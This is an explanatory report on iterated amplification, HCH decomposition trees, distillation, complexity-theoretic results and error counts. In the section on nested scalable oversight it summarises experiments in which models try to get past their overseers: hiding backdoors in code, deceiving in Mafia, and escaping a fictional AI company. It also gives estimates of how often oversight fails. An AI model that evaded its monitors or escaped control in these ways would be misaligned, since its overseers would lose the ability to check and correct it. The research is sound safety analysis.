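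Answering the leaves takes only computation, but each split above them takes somebody's attention. In the trees with two subquestions per split, halving takes 15 splits and the step law takes 32,767. An overseer who spent one minute on each split, including combining the replies, would need 15 minutes for halving and 546 hours for the step law. Other people could do some of the splitting, and so could copies of the helper if they are good at it, though a model that can't answer a question may not be able to divide it either.

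The exponential growth depends on both subquestions staying hard. Suppose instead that one is 4 easier than the question it came from and the helper can already answer the other. Then each level adds one hard question and one easy one, and the tree for D = 64 has 31 questions, as many as the halving tree. This is close to the flat sequence of subquestions we started with, except that each hard question is now a step toward the next.

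The two laws can also describe the same tree. In a toy problem from Christiano and colleagues, the task is to add up a function over all strings that match a pattern, and each split fills in one blank. If difficulty is the number of blanks, each split lowers it by one, and six blanks give 2⁶ = 64 leaves. If difficulty is the number of matching strings, each split halves it, and 64 strings give 64 leaves. The work grows exponentially relative to the length of the question. A pattern with twenty blanks is still a short question, but its tree has about a million leaves.

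Questions about the world do not split so evenly. Christiano and colleagues write out by hand part of the tree for comparing two transit designs. They split usefulness and total cost into seven subquestions, and those seven into 17. One of the 17 is to evaluate "our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much people care about the present compared with the future. That does not seem smaller than the question it came from, which is about trading off immediate and distant costs. If some branches stop getting easier, neither law applies to them, and the recurrence has no solution because they never reach h.

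Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that splitting an interesting problem and solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They report that running their five decompositions directly as recursive programs is inefficient on all the toy problems. They use distillation to avoid working through the full tree of subquestions.

### The unlimited tree

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which Christiano first posted in January 2016, describes what happens if we remove the limits on the tree. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

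HCH is a decomposition tree with a copy of the same person at every node, including the leaves, and no limit on the number of levels or copies. The ability bound is whatever that person can answer unaided in the time allowed. Christiano offers HCH as the best precise definition he has of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he grants that it has plenty of problems. Nobody could build it, but it gives amplification a target that real systems can approximate.

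The definition does not guarantee that the splitting ever ends. As a commenter called Vaniver noted under the post, if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the process continues forever and nobody does any work. Vaniver suggested that Hugh answer any question he can and split the others, perhaps passing down a note of how far the splitting has gone, and that he be free to report that he made no progress. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, gave a stricter condition, that every subquestion must be smaller than the question it came from, on some scale that can't decrease forever.

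Without such a condition, HCH may not have a definite answer. If each copy only repeats what the next one tells it, any answer fits the definition, including a false one. A commenter, cousin_it, worried about worse cases, such as a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to give the same answer. paulfchristiano agreed that there can be many solutions when the splitting never ends. He thought somebody would have to rule out the bad ones, and he would not count on a method finding the good one by luck.

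One of the toy problems has this structure. Christiano and colleagues' algorithm for finding the first step on the shortest path between two points in a network begins by asking for that same first step. If it were run as a recursive program, it would never reach a question that needs no further splitting. It is useful only because the helper in training can already give a guess, which the algorithm then compares with alternatives.

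cousin_it asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had a day to think and could ask ten questions of the level below. Such a tree would do 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years, though the person at the top would still have one day and read ten replies. paulfchristiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could pass references to longer texts. He added that the answer depends on the person and is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Nobody in the tree has longer than that, so the understanding would have to be in what the copies write to each other, and the guess isn't based on any example of people doing this.

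### Finite versions of the tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes ways to solve a task with at most n calls to people who each have fifteen minutes. The simplest, *one-shot* answering, gives the task to one worker and returns the reply, so it can solve whatever a person can solve in fifteen minutes.

In *iteration*, n workers take on the task in turn. Each sees the task, the number of calls left and the previous worker's partial answer, and can leave notes for the next worker. Total thinking time is no longer the limit, but all progress has to fit into notes that one worker can read, improve and pass on within 15 minutes.

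*Recursion* produces the tree by letting each worker put subquestions to other workers, who can do the same. In Ought's example, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then asks someone to add the two results to 5,019, and returns 1,761,669. Unlike in iteration, nobody has to hold the whole task in their notes, and separate branches can proceed at the same time. If the workers at each level run in parallel, the waiting time depends on the number of levels, which is only 15 for the 32,768 leaves above.

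The limit n now has to cover a whole tree of subquestions, so Ought gives each worker a budget of calls. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how many of those calls the subquestion may use, and gets back any left over. Workers therefore have to decide which branches are worth exploring before they see any of the answers.

If a worker's fifteen minutes keep running while they wait for replies, the entire tree must finish within the top worker's fifteen minutes. If the clock stops, the worker gets extra time to think, which breaks the rule that each person works only briefly. Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a different worker pick up the page when the reply arrives, but this loses anything the first worker had in mind and did not write down.

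Recursion alone can't handle a large input, such as a list of a million items to sort. Ought therefore adds *pointers to data*, the references to longer texts that its software also uses. A worker asked to multiply #1 by #2 can look up the number behind either pointer, or pass both pointers on without looking. A worker summarising a book can open the first sentence, which comes with a pointer to the rest.

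In theory, adding pointers to recursion or iteration allows the workers to carry out any computation that a computer could, given enough calls. Ought's argument uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of rules. Each worker carries out one step, needs to see only the current place on the tape, and can reach the rest through pointers.

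In the scheme described so far, a worker's job ends once they answer. *Pointers to agents* let others refer back to a worker at a given point in an exchange, and *follow-up messages* continue the exchange from that point. After asking for the size of an American football field, you can ask "What about a soccer field?" without repeating the context. You can also return to an earlier point and ask something else, or tell one worker to let two others debate a question and report their arguments. Follow-up messages also let a worker challenge an answer rather than just accept or reject it. Ought would again use a new person who reads the earlier record, because a person can't be restored to an earlier state.

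In *weak HCH*, the copies exchange only plain questions and answers, while *strong HCH* also lets them use pointers and send follow-up messages. This difference determines what the unlimited tree can compute.

Ought's *Recursive amplification*, another chapter of the tutorial with the creatine example, extends that program to a small tree. At depth 0 the model answers directly, depth 1 is the earlier program, and at depth 2 the model also writes subquestions for the subquestions. If it writes five each time, depth 2 takes 31 calls to answer questions and six to write subquestions, or 37 in total. The program always splits down to the chosen depth and stops there, whether or not the model can handle the questions, so it may split easy ones and leave hard ones whole. The recurrence assumes that the model chooses between answering and splitting, which Ought leaves as an exercise.

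### Answering each question only once

The tree's total includes a question every time it comes up. Vaniver noted in the same discussion that the same lemma could be proved thousands of times in different branches of HCH because it is useful in many places. Even in the small transit tree, the branches on construction costs and maintenance costs both include a search for comparable projects.

If the system stores each answer and looks it up when the question comes back, it has to answer each different question only once. Suppose that in the tree of 65,535 questions under the step law, there are two ways to make a question simpler, and applying them in either order leads to the same subquestion. Then there is one different question at the top, two at the next level, three at the one after, and 136 in all. If no question comes up twice, storing answers saves no work.

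Another of the toy problems shows how far apart the two counts can be. The helper gets a list of 64 variables and must find the value of one of them. The first eight have given values, and each later variable is a known function of two earlier ones. The overseer looks up which two and asks for their values. If each variable depends on the two just before it, finding the last one takes a tree with about 591 billion leaves, although there are only 64 variables to evaluate. Such a list would be unlucky, because Christiano and colleagues drew the two earlier variables at random, and the average tree for the last variable then has only about 14 leaves.

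Ought calls this caching and applies it to people's individual decisions as well as to final answers. Before asking a worker what to do next, the system checks whether a worker has already seen exactly the same page. Pointers make matches much more common. For example, a worker who has to find the length of list #1, and learns that it isn't empty, asks for the length of the rest of the list and adds one. Since the worker never looked at its contents, the same response works for any nonempty list. Adding one more response, for the empty list, is enough to handle lists of every length.

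Caching works here because the workers know nothing except what is on the page. If they remembered earlier parts of the task, a stored response might depend on something that the new page doesn't show. Caching also requires the system to recognise that two questions are the same, which is easy for pairs of numbers and much harder for sentences. Ought suggests training a model to recognise questions that mean the same thing, but treats this as a matter for practical versions. Its main interest is what the arrangements could achieve with unlimited calls.

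### What the trees could solve in principle

Several authors have used complexity theory to study what unlimited calls could achieve. The theory groups problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length, n. P contains the problems a computer can solve in *polynomial* time, meaning time that grows like a power of n. PSPACE puts the same limit on memory but allows any amount of time, and EXP allows time up to 2 to the power of a polynomial in n. Each of these classes contains the one before it. The decidable problems, or R, are all those that some program can solve in finite time.

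The approach comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which replaces the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. If both debaters play perfectly, a debate with polynomially many statements can settle any problem in PSPACE, although the judge alone can only solve problems in P.

Their example is counting the primes up to some large number, say 2²⁰, which is about a million. A decomposition tree would halve the range 20 times, test each number and add up the results, which takes about a million leaves. In a debate, Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half he picks, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests to see whether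 it is prime. The debate follows one path down the tree, but only because Alice and Bob already know the counts.

Irving and colleagues also place amplification in PSPACE, by treating it as recursion with polynomially many levels. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, found that it goes beyond PSPACE when the number of levels has no such limit. In his terms, a training scheme *accesses* a class if, for every problem in it, the overseer has some strategy that makes any perfectly trained model solve the problem. The strategy must take only polynomial time, though the overseer can consult the model while carrying it out. The overseer has to know that the model is perfectly trained, but doesn't have to be able to check its answer.

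Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH reached PSPACE. Each copy receives a complete record of a Turing machine, including its tape, carries out one step, and asks the next copy to continue. The copies must read and write this record in polynomial time, so the tape can be only polynomially long, which limits the argument to PSPACE. The tree is a single chain (b = 1) that can be exponentially long.

A commenter then sketched a way to reach EXP. Hubinger agreed that he had understated what weak HCH can do, and he published a full version in July 2020. A machine that runs for exponential time may fill an exponentially long tape, which is too long to put into a question. But a question can specify one place on the tape at one moment, because even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

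The overseer asks what state the machine was in after the last step and what symbol it was reading. It can work this out from the state and symbol one step earlier and the symbols on either side, which take three subquestions. Finding what was in some other place on the tape takes at most two, also about the previous step. At step 0 the overseer knows the answers without help, because that is how the machine starts. A perfectly trained model gives the answers the overseer would give with the model's help, so it is right about step 0, which makes it right about step 1, and so on up to the last step.

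Every subquestion is exactly one step easier than its parent, so the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a machine that runs for 1,000 steps, the full tree has more than 10³⁰⁰ questions. Only about a million of them are different, because there are at most about 1,000 step numbers and 2,000 positions to ask about, and not all the combinations come up. Storing answers would make the computation feasible here, but not for a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, where even the different questions are too many.

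Strong HCH removes the limit on the tape's length. The copies pass the tape along as a chain of pointers, so each copy handles only the part next to the current position, and the questions stay short however long the tape gets. Hubinger concludes that strong HCH can solve every decidable problem. Ought similarly claims that pointers let the workers carry out any computation.

### Whether the results say anything about real systems

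One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that the results undermine the schemes they describe. A perfectly trained model would solve problems outside P, but nobody can build a machine that solves large cases of such problems in a reasonable time. So nobody can build a perfectly trained model, and the existing arguments for the safety of these schemes, which are about perfectly trained models, don't establish that anything we could build is safe. For PSPACE, this argument assumes that PSPACE is larger than P, which almost everyone believes but nobody has proved. EXP has been proved to be larger than P.

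Hubinger accepted much of this. He replied that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily carry over to real ones, but that this need not count against a scheme. It means that someone has to find guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal. His own proofs offer no such guarantees because they depend on the model being right about every earlier step, and a single wrong answer at step 10 can change everything after it.

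Another commenter defended the exercise by comparing it with reinforcement learning, where researchers like to start from a method that provably reaches the best policy under ideal conditions, even if the practical version doesn't meet those conditions. The comparison seems fair, because there would be little reason to try a scheme with imperfect models if it couldn't solve hard problems even with perfect models and unlimited calls. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because so many schemes pass.

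The same commenter doubted that complexity classes describe people at all. A person can solve a small case of a problem thought to lie outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with input size, while people are mostly limited by fixed time and attention. He also found the debate result more persuasive than Hubinger's proofs. Debaters who narrow down a disagreement are doing roughly what one would hope for in a real debate, but nobody expects an overseer to answer a question about transit policy by simulating a Turing machine.

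Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They took the results to show that debate might be limited by the models and our ability to train them rather than by the human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that newer work gives similar guarantees for debaters with limited computing power, which answers part of the objection for debate.

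## Training the helper on the answers it helped produce

Under the step law, a decomposition tree grows exponentially with the question's difficulty, and each new question needs its own tree. Distillation avoids both problems. The overseer and the helper answer many questions that lie just above the helper's ability bound, and the developers train the helper to give those answers directly. The bound rises, so questions that the overseer used to split can now serve as subquestions for harder ones. One cycle of amplification followed by distillation is a *round*.

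OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the cycle with the task of defending a computer network. It assumes that a person can split any piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces alone. Defending a set of servers and routers splits into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces is deciding whether a single line in a log file is suspicious. People first demonstrate these small tasks, and the helper learns from the demonstrations. People then split slightly larger tasks into pieces that the helper can now do, and the helper learns to give the combined answers. If this keeps working, the helper eventually does the whole task by itself, although nobody showed it a correct answer to the whole task.

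### How much work the training saves

Suppose a question has difficulty 128 under the step law, the helper's ability bound is 4, and each split produces two subquestions that are each 4 easier. The question's tree has about 2.1 billion leaves. With distillation, each round raises the bound by 4, so the helper reaches 128 after 31 rounds. If each round needs 10,000 training questions with two subquestions each, all 31 rounds take 620,000 calls to the helper. Afterwards, the helper can answer any question of this difficulty in one call.

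For a question of difficulty 64 the advantage is smaller. The 15 rounds take 300,000 calls, while the tree has 32,768 leaves. Building the tree is therefore better for a single such question, and distillation uses fewer calls only from the tenth question onwards. Both counts exclude the computation used in training and hold only if the helper learns each round's answers perfectly.

Distillation alone does not save the overseer's time. In the first example, the overseer has to split 310,000 training questions, which takes more than 5,000 hours at one minute each. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model to do the overseer's part.

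### Four processes at once

The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues runs four processes at the same time. The second model, called the *overseer model*, learns to imitate the overseer.

1. The program draws a question at random from a chosen set. The overseer answers it with k subanswers from the current helper, and the program stores the transcript.
2. The overseer model trains on the stored transcripts, learning to predict each subquestion and each final answer.
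3. The program draws many more questions, and the overseer model answers them with the help of the helper's subanswers. This time the program keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. The helper trains on those pairs, learning to go straight from the question to the answer.

Only the first process takes the overseer's time. The overseer model should need far fewer examples than the helper, because it learns how to split questions and combine replies and never has to solve a whole task. But it has to keep training throughout, because the overseer's next step depends on the helper's last reply, and the replies change as the helper improves. Transcripts from the first hours, when most replies are useless, contain few examples of how to use a good one.

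At first the overseer can answer only the questions that need no help, and the helper learns to copy those answers. Its replies then help the overseer answer slightly harder questions, and the helper learns those answers in turn. The answers used for training keep changing because they depend on the helper's own replies. The program therefore generates them with an average of the helper's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 training batches, instead of the newest version. Early experiments suggested this made training more stable.

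Each training pair reflects a single level of splitting, and the helper is not trained on the subquestions. It may learn to solve the task in a quite different way, including by shortcuts that treat the question as a whole. Christiano and colleagues want this flexibility, but it leaves a supervisor with no written record of the steps behind a distilled answer.

The method resembles expert iteration, which AlphaGo Zero used to learn Go. A search through possible moves finds better moves than the network would pick alone, the network learns to pick them directly, and the improved network makes the search stronger. But expert iteration starts with a training signal, since the rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has to build up its signal during training.

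### The 2018 experiments

This report has already used four of Christiano and colleagues' five toy problems as examples. In the fifth, called union find, 64 points form eight separate networks, and one point in each network has a label. The task is to find the label of the network containing a given point. The overseer asks the helper for some point on the way to the labelled one, and then asks for the label of that point's network. A hand-written algorithm replaced the overseer, and Christiano and colleagues tried to call it as rarely as possible.

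| Problem | What a question asks | Calls to the hand-written decomposer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | where a card ends up after up to 63 identical shuffles | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | the value of one of 64 variables defined from earlier ones | 6,000 |
| Union find | the label of the network containing a point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
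| Wildcard search | the sum of a function over all strings matching a pattern | 10,000 |

The same kind of model, trained directly on the true answers by ordinary supervised learning, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five problems with a modest slowdown at worst, and it used roughly a thousand times fewer decomposer calls than supervised learning used examples. The two problems with the most complicated decompositions, union find and shortest path, also needed the most calls. The helper still trained on a vast number of question-and-answer pairs, but the two models produced those pairs without further calls to the decomposer. If a person had been the overseer, the saving that mattered would have been in decomposer calls.

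Training this way took about twice as much computation per question. Producing one pair takes several calls to each of the two models, and the program trains on each pair about ten times before discarding it, so making a pair takes about as much computation as learning from it. A parallel worker generated the pairs, so the elapsed training time did not increase. Asking many questions about the same list of variables or the same network made training about ten times faster, because the helper processed that material once and reused the result for every question about it.

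The only true facts in the training came from *primitive questions*, such as where a card goes after a single shuffle. When the overseer asked one, the program supplied the correct answer without the helper. Everything else had to build on those facts. A question about 63 shuffles splits into two about 31, which split into four about 15, then eight about 7 and 16 about 3. The overseer can answer questions about 3 shuffles from primitive questions alone. Christiano and colleagues found that the helper learned these levels roughly one after another. At each level, the helper was less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. That system was slightly less accurate than the helper had been one level down, because it needed several correct subanswers at once.

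Both methods also needed a curriculum of increasingly large problems. Training began with problems of size 8, such as a shuffle of eight cards, and moved to larger ones whenever the helper predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data, until it reached size 64.

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to training language models. A trained decomposer breaks each question into subquestions, which serve as hints on questions the model otherwise fails. The model is also trained to produce the solution from the question alone, because it won't get hints after training. Unlike amplification, the method starts from a dataset of questions with known answers, so it helps a model learn what people can already check.

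### What the experiments left out

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge four simplifications, including a hand-written decomposer and problems with known algorithms. Because the decomposer was hand-written, they say, the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. Choosing problems with known algorithms made the results easy to check, but the method is meant for tasks with no such algorithm.

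Third, the helper learned by imitating the amplified system's answers. For many important applications, the authors expect to use something like RLHF instead, with the amplified system replacing the human raters.

The last simplification concerns the set of training questions. It has to include the questions people care about and every subquestion that arises from them, or the helper will meet subquestions it has never trained on. In the shuffled-card problem, the researchers could arrange this by hand, and they gave each of the five levels a fifth of the questions. If they had picked the number of shuffles evenly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would have involved 32 or more shuffles, and only 3% would have involved two or three, the cases on which all the others depend. For a task like comparing transit designs, nobody knows in advance which subquestions will arise, and the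 paper leaves it to the system's designer to construct a suitable set.

### Stored work and repeated work

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) formally describes how the products of earlier work reduce later work, and its account fits distillation well. It defines the *least work* for a task as the least computation a system in a given state needs to reach a required standard, with a fixed limit on the length of any extra information supplied with the task. In one example, a program looks for a single correct string of bits by testing every candidate. A 20-bit string takes 1,048,576 tests. If someone supplies the first ten bits, it takes 1,024, and each further bit halves the number again.

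A subanswer is like one of those supplied bits. It saves work on the current question, but the next question needs new subanswers. Distillation changes the helper's state, so the saving remains without anyone supplying the information again. Sunehag uses the term *work-reducing information* for retained information that lowers the minimum work needed, and names distillation and expert iteration as ways to produce it. Training can also save work even when it makes no new answer possible. If a model gives the right answer in one attempt out of ten, it needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of success, provided something can recognise the right answer. If training raises the rate to four in ten, five attempts are enough.

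The helper may store a list of answers or a method. Sunehag illustrates a stored method with a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds the value of its right-hand neighbour, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. Following this rule to find one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates. But whenever the number of steps is a power of two, such as 1,024, the result is the sum of two of the starting cells, so a short program can find and add them. A method like this helps with problems of any size, while stored answers help only with the cases they cover.

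Checking the short program's answer by following the rule step by step would still take all 524,800 updates, so using the program saves work only if there is some other reason to trust it. The same is true of a distilled helper. It gives in one call an answer that might have taken a tree of two billion leaves, but an overseer who rebuilt the tree to check the answer would redo all the work that training had saved.

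Sunehag measures the work of making a system capable separately, as *acquisition depth*. In the example of difficulty 64, acquisition depth includes the 300,000 training calls, while using the trained helper takes one call. Acquisition depth depends on the starting point, and fine-tuning a model already trained on a large body of text can take much less work than training a new one.

He also distinguishes *cumulative deepening* from *recursive gain*. In cumulative deepening, each stage builds on earlier products and so reaches results that would have taken more and more work from the original starting point. In recursive gain, a system must also help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Amplification under the step law is cumulative deepening without recursive gain, because every round takes 20,000 calls and raises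 the bound by 4.

### From the gain per round to the number of rounds

paulfchristiano describes progress between rounds through *reachability*. A *policy* is any rule that turns inputs into outputs, so a helper is a policy. The developers can only run policies from some limited class, for example everything that a ten-layer neural network can compute. One policy is at least as good as another if we would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise. Policy C is reachable from policy A if a chain of policies in the class leads from A to C, and each one in the chain is no better than the amplification of the one before. The chain can start from a policy that outputs nothing, whose amplification is just the overseer working alone. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from there.

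Each link in the chain is one round. The definition allows the next policy to be worse after distillation than the amplified system it comes from, but doesn't limit the length of the chain. To work out how many rounds are needed, we have to know how much each one improves the policy.

Suppose amplification raises the ability bound by s in each round and distillation loses l of that. Getting from a bound of h to a difficulty of D then takes

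(D − h)/(s − l)

rounds. For D = 64, h = 4 and s = 4, this is 15 rounds if nothing is lost, and 20 if distillation loses 1 of every 4 points. If each subquestion is half as hard as its parent, amplification doubles the bound instead. If distillation then keeps a fraction f of the amplified bound, the number of rounds is

ln(D/h)/ln(2f).

With f = 1 this takes four rounds, and with f = ¾ it takes seven. With f = ½ the helper never improves, because each round of training loses exactly what amplification gained.

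The same arithmetic applies to Christiano and colleagues' example, in which ten copies do 10% better than one. If the trained helper keeps all of that gain, performance grows tenfold in 25 rounds. If distillation loses 5% of the amplified system's performance each time, it takes 53 rounds. If it loses 10%, the helper gets about 1% worse with every round. A small gain is therefore enough only if training loses less than amplification gains.

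Distillation may also get around diminishing returns within a question. Under the 10/n law, the overseer needed about 11,200 subquestions to reduce a gap of 100 to 1, but the first ten remove about 29. If the developers could then train the helper so that the gap stayed at 71 and the next subanswer again removed 10, four rounds of ten subquestions would be enough. The gains can start afresh after each round in the toy problems, where every level poses the same kind of question at a slightly larger size. In other domains, the retrained helper may find the same things hard as before.

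*Ask to Distill* (2026) describes three rounds in which a small language model learned to write code from a larger one, with new practice questions made for the improved student each time. The first round raised average accuracy on three sets of coding problems from 29.03% to 40.53%. The next two rounds together added 0.44 points, even though the comparison used the best result seen within each round. This is not amplification, because the larger model, and therefore the student's target, never improved. But it is a case where repeating distillation achieved little by itself. In amplification, any further gain has to come from the improved helper making the amplified system better.

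*When a worse helper is more useful.* Chris_Leong criticized reachability in a comment under paulfchristiano's post, pointing out that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one. For instance, we might prefer a helper that writes polished summaries when we read its replies one at a time, while an overseer makes more progress with one that returns plain figures. The definition of reachability allows a chain to pass through the worse policy, so a target can be reachable even if nobody knows which policies to choose along the way. Hoagy added that there may be exponentially many candidates and no clear way to pick out the useful ones. Training does not solve this, because it rewards the helper for matching the amplified system's answers rather than for being useful in the next round.

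In the same discussion, Rohin Shah pointed out that two policies may not be comparable, since one can be better at chemistry and the other at law. Either one then counts as "no better than" the other, so the wording lets a chain move to a policy that the amplified system doesn't match. Shah would instead require the amplified system to be at least as good as the next policy. He also doubted that starting from a weak policy makes the problem easier, because if weak policies were easy to amplify efficiently, one could start from a network with random settings and repeat the process until it solved everything. He thought the real advantage is that amplification can use a lot of time and computation.

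### Subtasks the helper cannot learn

With distillation, unlike with the full tree, the helper has to learn the subtasks at every level before the overseer can build on them. In Christiano's version of this condition, learning the whole set of subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. If it is, some branches get stuck, even though the full tree would solve the problem.

Translation shows how this could happen. Models learn to translate from large numbers of example sentences. An overseer who decomposes the task might ask what each phrase could mean, whether it is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and how likely each reading is in context. Answering those subquestions takes a linguist's skills, which may be harder for a model to learn than translation itself. In that case, an AI system that learned by amplification would fall behind one that learned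 from examples, and developers would have a reason to use the second.

Predicting a property of a molecule raises the same difficulty. If the overseer knows quantum mechanics, one of the subtasks may be to simulate the molecule, which seems much harder to learn than predicting the one property. If the overseer doesn't know quantum mechanics, one of the subtasks is to discover it.

Christiano accepts that this is a general restriction on the method. Without it, he argues, the problem would be nearly trivial, because the people in an unlimited tree could do whatever research is needed to build a safe AI and then give it the question. But he thinks amplification only needs to find some structure that lets the trained model make the prediction, so the overseer doesn't have to use quantum mechanics. That structure may be a regularity that works for reasons nobody understands, in which case someone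 would have to argue separately that relying on it is safe.

Christiano defends relying on such regularities by comparing the model to a well-meaning human assistant. An assistant who notices that two things go together, but can't work out why, can do no better than act on the pattern with suitable caution. He would still call a model aligned if it did the same. He grants that a good outcome then also depends on what the model can detect, for example that a plan which looks good on paper would kill someone.

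This reply seems right about what to expect of a limited system, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. The complexity results about HCH apply to trees in which every node already works, whereas a trained helper can get only as far as its training can take it through the intermediate levels. The 2018 experiments don't test the condition, because nearly every subquestion in them was a smaller version of the question itself. One remedy is for the overseer to train separate models directly on data, such as measurements of molecules, and consult them in the next round. Christiano thought the method might end up looking like this, though he expected more natural ways to combine amplification with direct training. He also thought amplification would probably still have to reproduce or verify most of the reasoning that such models do implicitly.

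### Checking each new model with the last one

A series of rounds is only as trustworthy as each round in it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculate how many rounds to use in *nested scalable oversight*, where each model has to check a stronger one. A trusted model, the Guard, oversees a somewhat stronger one, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted one and oversees the next.

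They measure ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model has a general rating and separate ratings for how well it plays Guard and Houdini in each game. They assume that a game rating is flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and is flat again once more ability no longer helps.

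Suppose both lines rise one point in the game for each point of general ability. Let G be the gap in general rating between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and S the gap between their ratings in the game. With n equal steps, each Houdini is G/n points more capable than its Guard. At equal ability the Houdini's lead in the game is S − G, which may be negative, so its lead at each step is S − G + G/n. All n steps have to succeed, so the probability of success is

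P(n) = (1 + 10^((S − G + G/n)/400))⁻ⁿ.

Each added step makes every contest easier for the Guard but adds another chance to fail. If G is 1,000 and S is 0, the success rate is 50% with one step, 90% with two and 95% with six, which is the maximum. It falls to 92% with 20 steps. If G is 500 and S is 300, the success rate is 15% with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three. A single step is best when the Houdini is at least as good as a Guard of equal general ability, so that S is at least G. When the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps approaches G ln(10)/400, or about one for every 174 points of general ability.

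Engels and colleagues then estimated the two lines for four games played by language models. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer by discussion. In Debate, a model takes the place of the human judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it, and in Wargames a model tries to escape from a fictional AI company while another tries to stop it. With a gap of 400 points in general rating and the best number of steps, the estimated rates of successful oversight are:

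| Game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guard's rating rises faster with ability than the Houdini's, and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gains more from extra ability than the Guard does, and two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, while one step is best beyond it.

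These percentages are rough. The models tested, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, spanned only 274 points in general rating, so a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and a model that deceived without being told to might behave differently. The experiments covered only single steps, and multiplying the probabilities assumes that failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the next.

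Amplification is also a different arrangement, because the new helper learns from answers the old one helped give and need not be an opponent. It still faces the general trade-off if every round has to go well, since smaller steps make each round easier but require more rounds. Engels and colleagues point out that repeating the whole process also adds risk. If one failed chain meant losing control for good, and each chain succeeded 95.2% of the time, as in the best case above, the chance of still being in control would fall to one half after about 14 chains.

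## What wrong answers do to the count

So far we have assumed that every subanswer is correct. Now let q be the helper's accuracy, the probability that a subanswer is right. Suppose for now that errors are independent, so a mistake on one subquestion doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. If the final answer is right only when all N subanswers are, it is right with probability qᴺ. A helper that is 99% accurate answers 50 subquestions all correctly about 61% of the time. For the 10/n overseer, who needed about 11,200 subquestions, the chance is less than one in 10⁴⁸. Raising that chance to 99% would require a helper that makes only about one mistake in every 1.1 million subquestions.

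A decomposition tree has the same problem at its leaves. At 99% accuracy per leaf, all 16 leaves of the halving tree are right 85% of the time, but the step-law tree, with 32,768 leaves, essentially always has at least one wrong leaf, even if nobody makes a mistake in splitting the questions or combining the answers.

Errors matter much less for some questions. If the overseer adds up 50 cost estimates of similar size, each off by a random 10% or so, the errors partly cancel and the total is off by about 1.4%. Errors also do less harm when later subanswers can undo them. If a right subanswer reduces the gap by 2 and a wrong one increases it by 2, average progress is 2(2q − 1) per subquestion. The overseer who needed 50 subquestions then needs about 62 at 90% accuracy and about 250 at 60%. But this model is too favorable, because the overseer may believe a wrong subanswer and think the gap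 has closed.

### Asking several copies and taking the majority

When every subanswer matters, the overseer can put each subquestion to several copies of the helper. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the overseer asks v copies, with v odd so that there are no ties. On average, qv of the copies are right. The majority is wrong only if fewer than half are right, which is a shortfall of at least (q − ½)v. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sum of independent random quantities strays from its average, says that this happens with probability at most exp(−2v(q − ½)²). The chance that at least one of N majorities is wrong is at most N times as large. If d is the highest chance of failure the overseer will accept, setting N exp(−2v(q − ½)²) equal to d gives

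v = ln(N/d)/(2(q − ½)²).

For 50 subquestions, an accuracy of 90% and a 1% chance of failure, v is about 27, so about 27 copies answer each subquestion. The number of calls grows from 50 to 1,350, but the copies can answer at the same time and a program can count the votes, so the overseer does little extra work.

The number of votes needed on each subquestion grows slowly with the number of subquestions. The overseer with 11,200 subquestions needs about 44 votes on each, and the one with 246 million needs about 75. Accuracy affects the number of votes far more. The overseer with 50 subquestions needs 426 votes on each at 60% accuracy and about 42,600 at 51%.

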